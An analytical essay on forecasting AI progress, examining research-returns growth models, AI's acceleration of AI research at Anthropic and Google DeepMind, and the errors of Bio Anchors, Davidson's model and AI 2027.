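The ratio λ/β therefore measures the returns to research. A one-off doubling of effort speeds up progress temporarily. Growth then returns to its old rate, leaving the technology 2^(λ/β) times as good as it would otherwise have been.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the formula to the whole economy. Davidson used the same kind of model for AI software and for chips, and measured effort by research spending.

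### Why the error starts small

In a hypothetical field where λ and β are both 1, effort has long grown at a continuous 10% a year, so the technology improves at the same rate. On the day of a forecast, effort growth jumps to 30%, but the forecaster extends the old trend.

| Years after the forecast | Improvement on the old trend | Improvement with faster growth in effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11× | 1.12× |
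| 2 | 1.22× | 1.27× |
| 5 | 1.65× | 2.2× |
| 10 | 2.7× | 7.4× |
| 20 | 7.4× | 135× |

After one year the technology is about 1% better than forecast, which is too small a difference to notice. After five years it is 31% better, and after ten it is 2.7 times as good as forecast.

The delay arises because a technology depends on all the research behind it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives this from the formula, in which A^β rises in proportion to the running total of S^λ. The example starts with research equal to ten years of work at the current rate. The faster growth adds about six weeks of work in the first year, but 46 years' worth over ten years, bringing the total to 74 years instead of 27. The technology's growth rate climbs slowly towards 30%, from 10% on the first day to 12% after a year, 21% after five years and 27% after ten.

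In an earlier example without this delay, performance sped up at once and reached 272 after five years, against a trend of 165. With the same research returns of 0.5 and λ between 0.5 and 1, the model gives only about 186 to 205.

The delay is shorter in a field that has grown very fast, because most of its research is recent. If effort has tripled every year, all the work so far equals about 11 months at the current rate. If effort then grows fivefold a year, the technology is 24% ahead of its old trend after one year. In AI, an unexpected surge in spending could therefore matter within a year or two, but only if it were very large.

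### Chips, crops and the whole economy

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether a fixed amount of research can sustain steady exponential growth. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but eventually required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

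In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues express this as a fall in research productivity, which is the technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For chips, this productivity fell by 6.8% a year while density grew by about 35% a year. Since density grew at a constant rate, research effort must have risen about as fast as productivity fell. Research returns were therefore roughly 35/6.8, or about 5. In the long run, 1% more effort produced about 5% more density, even though ideas got harder to find.

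Growth in effort was still essential. If λ is 1 and the industry had kept its early-1970s number of researchers, the model predicts that density growth would have slowed from 35% to about 9% a year over the next four decades, and density would have risen about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold. Forecasts that extrapolated Moore's law from time alone stayed accurate for so long because the industry kept adding researchers at a fairly steady pace.

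Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in almost every area they studied. It fell about 5% a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85% of the companies they sampled. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, but measured economic productivity has not grown any faster.

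Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether the result should surprise anyone. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and the next doubling took 25 times as many researchers as a doubling did then. Each researcher was therefore adding over a million times as many transistors per chip. On this view, it is odd to expect a fixed team to produce steady percentage growth. The objection is fair, but it concerns the definition of "harder". Forecasters usually extend percentage trends, and Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort needed to sustain those trends.

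### Estimates for software and AI

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts research returns for software at about 1.25. The figure comes from work by Erdil and colleagues on areas such as computer vision and computer chess. *GATE* allows for about an order of magnitude of uncertainty in β. If that means a factor of about three in either direction, returns could range from 0.4 to 4.

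*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an estimate by Whitfill in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which gives returns of about 1.39. A λ above 1 is unusual because it means doubling effort more than doubles the pace. For that to happen, researchers would have to help each other more than they get in each other's way.

The table applies these estimates to the earlier example, in which growth in effort jumps from 10% to 30% a year.

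| Field | λ | β | Research returns | Ten-year improvement, old trend | Ten-year improvement, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*) | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.31 | 1.37× | 1.75× |
| Software (*GATE*) | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 3.5× | 6.0× |
| AI software (Whitfill's estimate) | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.0× | 22× |

The two software estimates have similar research returns, but the forecaster's error after ten years is a factor of 1.7 with one and 5.6 with the other. Research returns determine the eventual growth rate, but how soon growth reaches that rate depends on the individual values of λ and β.

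λ and β are much harder to estimate individually than their ratio. In a field where effort and technology have both grown steadily, only λ/β can be estimated from the record. Falling productivity could mean that researchers are crowding each other, or that the remaining ideas are harder to find. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about the whole economy, where assuming more crowding lowers the estimate of β.

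The measure of output is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by a factor of nearly ten. It adds that much of the apparent improvement in algorithms may come from better training data, or from a handful of changes that help most in very large models. If it comes from those changes, part of the gain that analysts credit to researchers would depend on the size of the training run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise says that good estimates for the most advanced AI are difficult to obtain and that the evidence so far is inconclusive.

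A reasonable central guess for research returns in AI software is around 1, but the estimate is too uncertain for a forecast rerun with the true inputs to be reliable to within a factor of two.

### Why more money may buy little

More funding produces more research only if it pays for more people or equipment. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that part of US government research funding simply raises scientists' pay, because the supply of scientists responds slowly to demand. AI looks like a strong case of this, since OpenAI's British arm has staff costs of £2.3 million per employee.

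Bloom and colleagues adjust for general growth in graduate pay by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. Their 23-fold rise is therefore in the number of researchers that the money could have hired. This adjustment would work less well for AI if pay there has grown faster than other graduates' earnings.

A stronger reply is that AI companies spend heavily on things other than pay. Anthropic spends about $7.5 million a year per employee on compute, well over twice the average staff cost at OpenAI's British arm. But chips can become scarce too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that compute prices might be rising, in which case a growing compute budget also buys less than it seems to.

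Large fields may absorb new ideas slowly. Johan Chu and James Evans argued in 2021 that when researchers in a field publish very many papers each year, scholars rely on papers that are already widely cited, and new ideas are less likely to get noticed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see a wider "production-progress paradox" in science. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they consider, stayed constant or slowed. They blame incentives as well as limited attention, since researchers who need to publish many papers avoid risky projects. They expect AI to worsen the problem by making papers easier to produce.

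Measures of scientific progress are weak, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. One of them, which uses citation patterns to identify disruptive work, does not count AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes. Progress in AI is easier to measure, and benchmark scores have mostly risen faster than forecasters expected while the number of papers grew rapidly. Companies also depend less on citations to spread ideas. If a training method raises scores in one team's experiments, other teams in the company have good reason to adopt it. The paradox therefore seems to describe university science better than it describes the leading AI companies, and it gives little reason to expect that their extra researchers achieve nothing.

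New researchers also take time to train, and that time is growing. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patents at older ages and working in larger teams. He took this as a sign that people must learn more before they can contribute anything new.

Training time delays the benefit of growth but does not cancel it. If recruits need two years to become productive and a field grows by 20% a year, its productive workforce also grows by 20% a year, two years behind the headcount. The delay matters when hiring suddenly speeds up, because the extra people contribute nothing at first. AI companies can avoid part of the delay by hiring people who have already trained at universities or competitors, but this adds nobody to the field.

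### Researchers or compute for experiments

AI companies have increased compute much faster than staff, so the value of their spending depends on which of the two limits progress. Researchers think of possible improvements and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, and that without researchers there would be no experiments worth running.

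Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Software progress here means better training methods, not larger training runs. Software would improve 3.5 times as fast with ten times the researchers and the same compute, and 2.8 times as fast with ten times the compute and the same researchers. A company would need ten times as much of both to make progress ten times as fast.

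The formula assumes that a company can always make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. Someone who thinks compute is the limit would reject that. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, as every lorry driver needs a lorry, extra researchers achieve nothing until more chips arrive. If good ideas are the scarce input, more chips won't help until the company has more researchers.

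If a company's researchers increase by 50% a year and its compute increases fourfold, its combined research effort grows about 2.3-fold a year under Greenblatt's formula. If research instead requires the two inputs in fixed proportions, effort grows at the rate of the scarcer one, which is 1.5-fold a year for researchers and fourfold for compute.

The exponents are rough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and compute equal weight and calls the model very simple. Under either version, though, neither headcount nor compute spending alone is an adequate measure of effort.

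### AI systems as added researchers

Compute can also do some of the researchers' work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the labour of AI systems as compute multiplied by their efficiency, L = C × A. With a given number of chips, AI that runs twice as efficiently does twice as much research. Putting this in place of S in the research model gives

growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

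Better technology still makes further ideas harder to find, but it now also supplies more researchers to look for them. If λ is larger than β, so that research returns exceed 1, the second effect is stronger and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. If returns are below 1, progress slows. Each 1% added to the total research done so far changes the growth rate by (λ/β − 1)%, which is a rise of 0.25% with *GATE*'s returns of 1.25 and a fall of about 0.7% with the whole-economy value of 0.31.

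If AI systems replace researchers but every test still needs compute, the returns needed for progress to feed on itself are considerably higher. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 then applies to the labour, so returns must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Both software estimates are below that. The dispute over compute therefore affects whether AI research would keep accelerating or only speed up for a time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates making AI cheaper from making it more capable, and in its model progress accelerates only if the returns to each exceed 1.

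These models mostly describe a future in which AI does all the research. The amount AI systems have already added to human researchers' work is more relevant to past forecasts.

### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to extracts quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

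The main public measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR cautioned that this figure was uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

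Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further caveats from METR. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

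Other things changed besides AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. METR also thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution had grown since.

Doubling the overall pace requires a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra works through the steps:

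1. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods. If each supplied half the growth before, and growth in compute stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.
2. Better methods need experiments as well as labour. With equal weights, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
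3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary boost may be about ten times.

A tenfold boost in this sense means each researcher works ten times as fast. That is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because extra people duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same effect.

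Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls. Users of its most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. An earlier report of a fourfold gain met with disbelief in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew that people tend to overrate such gains, gave the lowest estimates.

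More objective measures also have problems. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that if the code were as good as before, such a rise would mean coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output under every economic model he tried (Kwa 2026), although some of his colleagues disagree. Experiments would settle the matter better, but METR found in early 2026 that many software developers would no longer take part in a trial that required them to work without AI. Those who dropped out were probably the ones AI helped most.

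Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and METR's public statement rules out only faster growth in *training* compute. He calculates that allowing for the extra experiment compute brings AI's share below 50%.

Under Greenblatt's formula, AI's share of a speedup depends on whether the analyst adds labour or compute first. Suppose AI doubles effective labour and experiment compute also doubles, both relative to their old trends, so that software improves twice as fast. AI's boost to labour alone would have made software improve 1.46 times as fast, which is 46% of the gain. If the analyst adds compute first, compute accounts for 37% of the gain and AI for the remaining 63%. AI's share in this example is therefore between 46% and 63%.

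Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal figures. Anthropic's compute spending jumped in 2026, which makes his argument plausible, though much of that compute served customers. METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, however, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

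By October 2026, someone who had extended Anthropic's old trend in October 2025 would have underestimated the company's progress by about 0.9 years' worth. If AI systems count as researchers, growth in research effort, which no hiring plan could have shown, explains a good part of that error, perhaps as much as 0.7 years on METR's figures and less on Tadepalli's.

Forecasters who had explicitly allowed for AI's help underestimated it too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

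### Google DeepMind's report

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up of its own AI research from start to finish, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. The company gave this finding in the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model and based it partly on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

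AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's corrections. People were also still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong. If those tasks limit how fast research moves, writing code faster speeds it up only a little.

Argon scored above Google DeepMind's trend, and the company credited greater investment and more compute. This fits the growth explanation, which implies that a forecaster who had extended the trend would have predicted too low a score because resources grew.

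In a *Financial Times* interview published on 30 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed the company's faster progress to AI that helps develop its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He may have had newer models in mind, since Google released another, Neon, in November. But an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

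The measured trend is less clear than the report's conclusion suggests. Google DeepMind's internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and 0.118 points a month after, or 1.3 times as fast. This matches the low figure that METR thought possible for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, and a speed-up of that size would be hard to detect with only about six months of data.

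## Forecasts that built growth in, and where their errors came from

Three well-known forecasts of advanced AI allowed for rapid growth in inputs. Two of them, from 2020 and 2023, still look too late, which suggests that underestimating input growth is not the only reason forecasts come out late. The third, from 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred.

### How Bio Anchors reached 2050

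Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report Biological Anchors, usually called Bio Anchors, forecast when a developer could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. By this she meant a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She separately estimated how much compute the training would need with 2020 methods and when anyone could pay for it.

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. It isn't obvious which computation to count, and she used six different answers, which Epoch AI summarised in a guide to the report:

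| Anchor | What it is based on | Median estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Everything one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
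| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Everything all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% of her probability for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. The horizon is roughly how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A system that answers true-or-false questions can be scored after each one, but a system that runs a company might need months.

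The medium-horizon estimate is about 300 billion times what GPT-3 used. To work out when developers could close such a gap, Cotra projected three trends:

- The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, the cost would double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall.
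- Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, also up to a limit.

After 2025, these trends multiply spending by about 1.41 a year, compute per dollar by 1.32, and algorithmic efficiency by about 1.3, so effective compute grows about 2.4-fold a year. At the prices in Cotra's 2022 update, $1 billion would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations in 2025. The medium-horizon estimate is about eight million times larger. At 2.4-fold a year, ignoring the limits, closing that gap takes about 18 years, until 2043.

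Across all the anchors, the model gave an 8% chance that enough compute would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

### Cotra expected plenty of spending

The Bio Anchors forecast was too late even though Cotra accounted for rising budgets. Her figure of $1 billion for a training run in 2025 implies that spending would grow 2.9-fold each year from GPT-3's $4.6 million in 2020. In 2023, that figure was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive run so far, according to Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. By then Cotra had come to think a $1 billion run by 2025 was less likely. Overestimating early spending should have made her forecast too early.

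The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the cost of training to grow slowly. When Hadshar put their figures for spending, prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, its median forecast moved from 2050 to about 2090. The slower growth in spending was the largest single reason for the shift.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the compute needed for a fixed result to halve every 1.6 years. Their question covered only image recognition, though, where Cotra also expected faster progress than on transformative AI. So the growth explanation fits the superforecasters' inputs much better than Cotra's.

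### What Davidson added

Tom Davidson, whose 2021 work was on counting research attempts, published a more detailed version of Cotra's model in 2023 with two main changes.

In Bio Anchors, algorithms and chips improve at rates that Cotra chose. In Davidson's model, they improve in response to research spending, according to a formula like those growth economists use, and spending accelerates as AI becomes more valuable. AI also starts doing some of the research before it can do all of it. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value. Between those two levels, partly automated research speeds up progress.

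These changes brought the median forward by about ten years, to 2043, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. But the model started from modest growth in software research effort, 18% a year plus population growth. With research returns of 1.25, that improves algorithms by only about 24% a year.

Davidson's model is especially useful for testing the growth explanation because it specifies how research effort improves algorithms, so an analyst can rerun it with the actual growth.

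### Crox's comparison

In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer measurements. Scott Alexander discussed the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and applied them to Cotra's forecast too. He concluded that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and the price of compute, but had left out the lengthening of training runs and made their main error on algorithms.

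| Yearly growth | Forecast | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training run | 2.8× (implied) | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

With growth of 10.7-fold a year, the gap of eight million in the example above closes in less than seven years instead of 18.

However, the forecast of 3.6 for effective compute may be a mistake, because it matches Epoch AI's figure for compute alone. Crox put the growth in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold a year and the measured growth at about 12-fold. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 also multiply to about 2.4. The error is therefore worth splitting both ways.

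### Splitting the error

Compute and algorithmic progress multiply each other, so their errors add up only in logarithms. With Alexander's figures, the whole error is

ln(10.7 / 3.6) = 1.09

and the part from algorithms is

ln(3.0 / 1.3) = 0.84

Algorithmic progress therefore accounts for 0.84/1.09, or 77%, of the error, and compute for the other 23%. If the forecasts of spending and prices were nearly right, most of that 23% must come from longer training runs.

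With Crox's figures, the total error is ln(12/2.5) = 1.57, of which algorithms account for 53% and compute for 47%. Davidson's model also looks less accurate on spending. In the model, spending on training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year, while Crox used a measured rate of about 2.5-fold. That difference makes up 18% of the total error.

Algorithms are the larger part either way, but how much larger depends on which forecast figure is right.

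Growth rates explain only part of the gap between Davidson's date and more recent ones. Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, then lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He based the lower requirement on his guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

| Version of Davidson's model | AI can do all economic tasks |
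|---|---|
| Original | about 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Alexander credited the new growth rates with bringing the forecast to 2030. In Crox's runs, faster growth in compute and algorithms accounts for about five of the 11 years if that change is applied first and about three if it is applied second. The rest comes from a lower compute requirement, which is unrelated to growth. Crox's overall average was 2030 because he also ran scenarios in which growth slows.

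It is too early to grade these dates, but not the growth rates behind them, which were too low.

### Why algorithms improved faster than forecast

Cotra took her figure mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best system of 2019 needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet had. The compute needed had therefore halved every 16 months, which is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

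Ajeya Cotra then lowered the rate. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition but not on transformative AI, which did not exist. Transformative AI might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model, and when she released the draft, she warned that many of its inputs were uncertain.

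By December 2022, Epoch AI had used historical data to estimate a halving time of only nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year, as Hadshar noted. With this estimate, the error on algorithms splits into three steps:

| Step | Yearly algorithmic progress | Share of the algorithmic error |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's downward adjustment | 1.3× to 1.7× | 31% |
| A later estimate from historical data | 1.7× to 2.5× | 48% |
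| Epoch AI's more recent figure | 2.5× to 3.0× | 21% |

The first two steps account for nearly four-fifths of the error, and they mostly concern how fast algorithms had been improving before 2020. Growth in research after 2020 can hardly have caused Cotra to misjudge that earlier progress. The split is rough because the later estimates use somewhat different data and tasks.

Alexander explains the misjudgement by pointing to later research, which found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the gains. The most advanced AI systems work on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve.

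Davidson's rule supports the opposite conclusion. With research returns of 1.25, algorithms improve threefold a year if research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 ≈ 3.0. On this account, the forecast was too low because effort grew 2.4-fold a year instead of about 1.2-fold. Crox used 2.4 in his updated model, but he chose the figure because it gives the right answer, not because he had counted researchers or experiments.

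Still, 2.4 is not far-fetched. In the earlier example of a company whose researchers increase by 50% a year while its compute quadruples, combined research effort grows 2.3-fold a year. Under Davidson's rule, algorithms would then improve 2.8-fold a year, which would remove 93% of the error on algorithms. If only researchers matter, effort grows 1.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 1.7-fold, which would remove 29% of the error. If effort across the field grew only as fast as Davidson's count of AI papers, 11% a year, algorithms should have improved more slowly than he and Cotra predicted.

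Both accounts could be true. Research effort may have been growing very fast since before 2020, causing algorithms to improve very fast too. That growth would then explain the progress but not Cotra's error, because she could have been roughly right by measuring the existing trend correctly, without knowing how many researchers companies would hire.

### How much unforeseen growth could explain

The share of the error that belongs to growth depends on what someone is willing to count as unforeseen growth. Each row in this table adds to the one above it:

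| What counts as unforeseen growth | Share with Alexander's figures | Share with Crox's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute for training | about 0% | 18% |
| All compute for training, including longer runs | 23% | 47% |
| Also the rise in algorithmic progress from 2.5× to 3.0× | 39% | 58% |
| Also all algorithmic progress that 2.3-fold growth in effort would produce | 95% | 96% |

For Cotra, the third row seems the most reasonable upper limit. She extended a trend in algorithms and made no separate forecast of research effort, so her misreading of that trend should not count as unforeseen growth. The last row is more defensible for Davidson, who gave a figure for the growth in effort. It holds only if the leading companies' effort grew about 2.3-fold a year and the rule linking effort to algorithms is right.

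A few measurements would narrow the range. The most useful would be yearly figures for how many people at the leading companies work on better training methods and how much compute they use for experiments. Total headcount and compute spending are too broad to settle the question.

Separate estimates of algorithmic progress for each year would also help explain the error. If progress was already close to threefold a year in 2018, Cotra misread the past. If it rose from 1.7-fold to threefold as budgets grew, the growth explanation becomes much stronger. Researchers could make these estimates by training systems with the methods of 2018, 2020 and 2022 on the same data and at several sizes, then comparing how much compute each year's methods need to reach the same scores.

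### Doubts about the threefold figure

These calculations all assume algorithmic progress of 3.0-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes that figure to better data as well as new training techniques. If companies mostly bought the better data, some of the gain credited to algorithms came from spending rather than better methods, and spending would account for more of the forecast error.

Algorithmic progress is difficult to measure. Epoch AI had few systems to compare and had to combine results from different tests. If the developers with the best algorithms also tend to use the most compute, Epoch AI could have credited compute with gains that came from algorithms, and so underestimated algorithmic progress. It could have overestimated that progress if the best algorithms came from developers with little compute.

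If the true figure were 1.5-fold a year, as in Crox's most conservative scenario, effective compute would have grown 5.4-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. With Alexander's forecast figures, the total error would then shrink from 1.09 to 0.41 on a log scale, and algorithms would account for only about 35% of it.

Two years after the Bio Anchors report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also said the model was overconfident because it treated important growth rates as single fixed numbers. Since growth compounds for decades in the model, a small range around 1.3 would have given a much wider range of dates.

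### AI 2027 and its first year

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, went further than Davidson. In its scenario, compute and AI companies' revenue grow very quickly, and AI increasingly speeds up AI research. These trends take AI from fully automated coding to superintelligence by the end of 2027.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the 2025 predictions in the scenario they had co-written with what had happened. They found that, overall, measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. This forecast had built in fast growth and erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred.

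| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Growth in compute | fast | mostly on pace |
| Speed-up of research from AI | – | behind pace |

Compute mostly grew as fast as the scenario required, and revenue grew slightly faster. Correcting these inputs would therefore change the forecast little, so nearly all of its error must come from its assumptions about how much progress they would produce. The size of the largest training run may be an exception. Lifland and Kokotajlo were very unsure, but as far as they could tell, no company had clearly used more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025.

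Their estimate of AI's effect on research was behind the forecast mainly because they now thought AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had first assumed. As a result, their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

The 65% is a rough number because the authors graded their own predictions and the result depends on how they averaged them. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58–66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%, with a median of 84%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against the path the authors' model was meant to produce, but at 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

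At 65% of the predicted pace, the events that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In their model, then, slower growth in inputs would delay these events by half a year to a year. This is the growth explanation in reverse, with slower expected growth leading to later predicted dates.

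### The November 2026 forecasts

That adjustment for slower growth left out AI's effect on research, which mattered by November. By then, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI speed-up was about five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. Nine months earlier, they had judged it to be behind.

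They then shortened their forecasts sharply. They focused on the "superhuman AI researcher" milestone, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without its AI ones. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In the November update, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

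They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Keeping only those runs of their older model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

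The methods rely heavily on evidence about one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The last date also becomes later if the model must match the smaller speed-up estimated for May 2026.

Lifland and colleagues have not settled on why their older model gave such a low probability to what METR found. If AI systems count as researchers, the forecasters underestimated growth in research effort. Their model did include AI's help with research, but they misjudged how much research AI would be able to do.

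The same group's forecasts were too fast in 2025 and, on the measure the group considers most important, too slow in 2026. A habit of underestimating growth would not explain both errors.

### Scoring forecasts by improvement per dollar

Another test of the growth explanation is whether forecasters correctly predicted progress per dollar. If the 2021 forecasters expected less investment than occurred, they might have underestimated benchmark scores while being right, or even too optimistic, about progress per dollar.

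Suppose a forecaster expects spending on the best system to double and its score to rise by 20 points, but spending rises eightfold and the score rises by 50 points. Progress is much faster than predicted, but an eightfold rise is three doublings, so each doubling brings about 17 points. The forecaster was slightly too optimistic about the gain per doubling.

Points per doubling of the budget is a better measure here than points per dollar. Points per dollar would stay constant only if the tenth million bought as much as the first, but benchmarks have a maximum score, and research usually brings diminishing returns. A forecaster could therefore have expected points per dollar to fall as the budget grew.

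Nobody seems to have scored the 2021 benchmark forecasts this way. The main obstacle is that Hypermind asked its forecasters to predict scores, but not how much money or compute would produce them. In his review of the first year, Steinhardt did not name higher investment as a reason for the misses.

It is also unclear which spending to count. Google built Minerva, which set the MATH record in 2022, on its language model PaLM, but it did not build PaLM just to do well on MATH. Training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations according to Epoch AI, roughly ten or more times as many as GPT-3. An analyst could count all of PaLM's cost, only the cost of the extra mathematical training, or everything Google spent on the experiments behind both, and the results would be very different.

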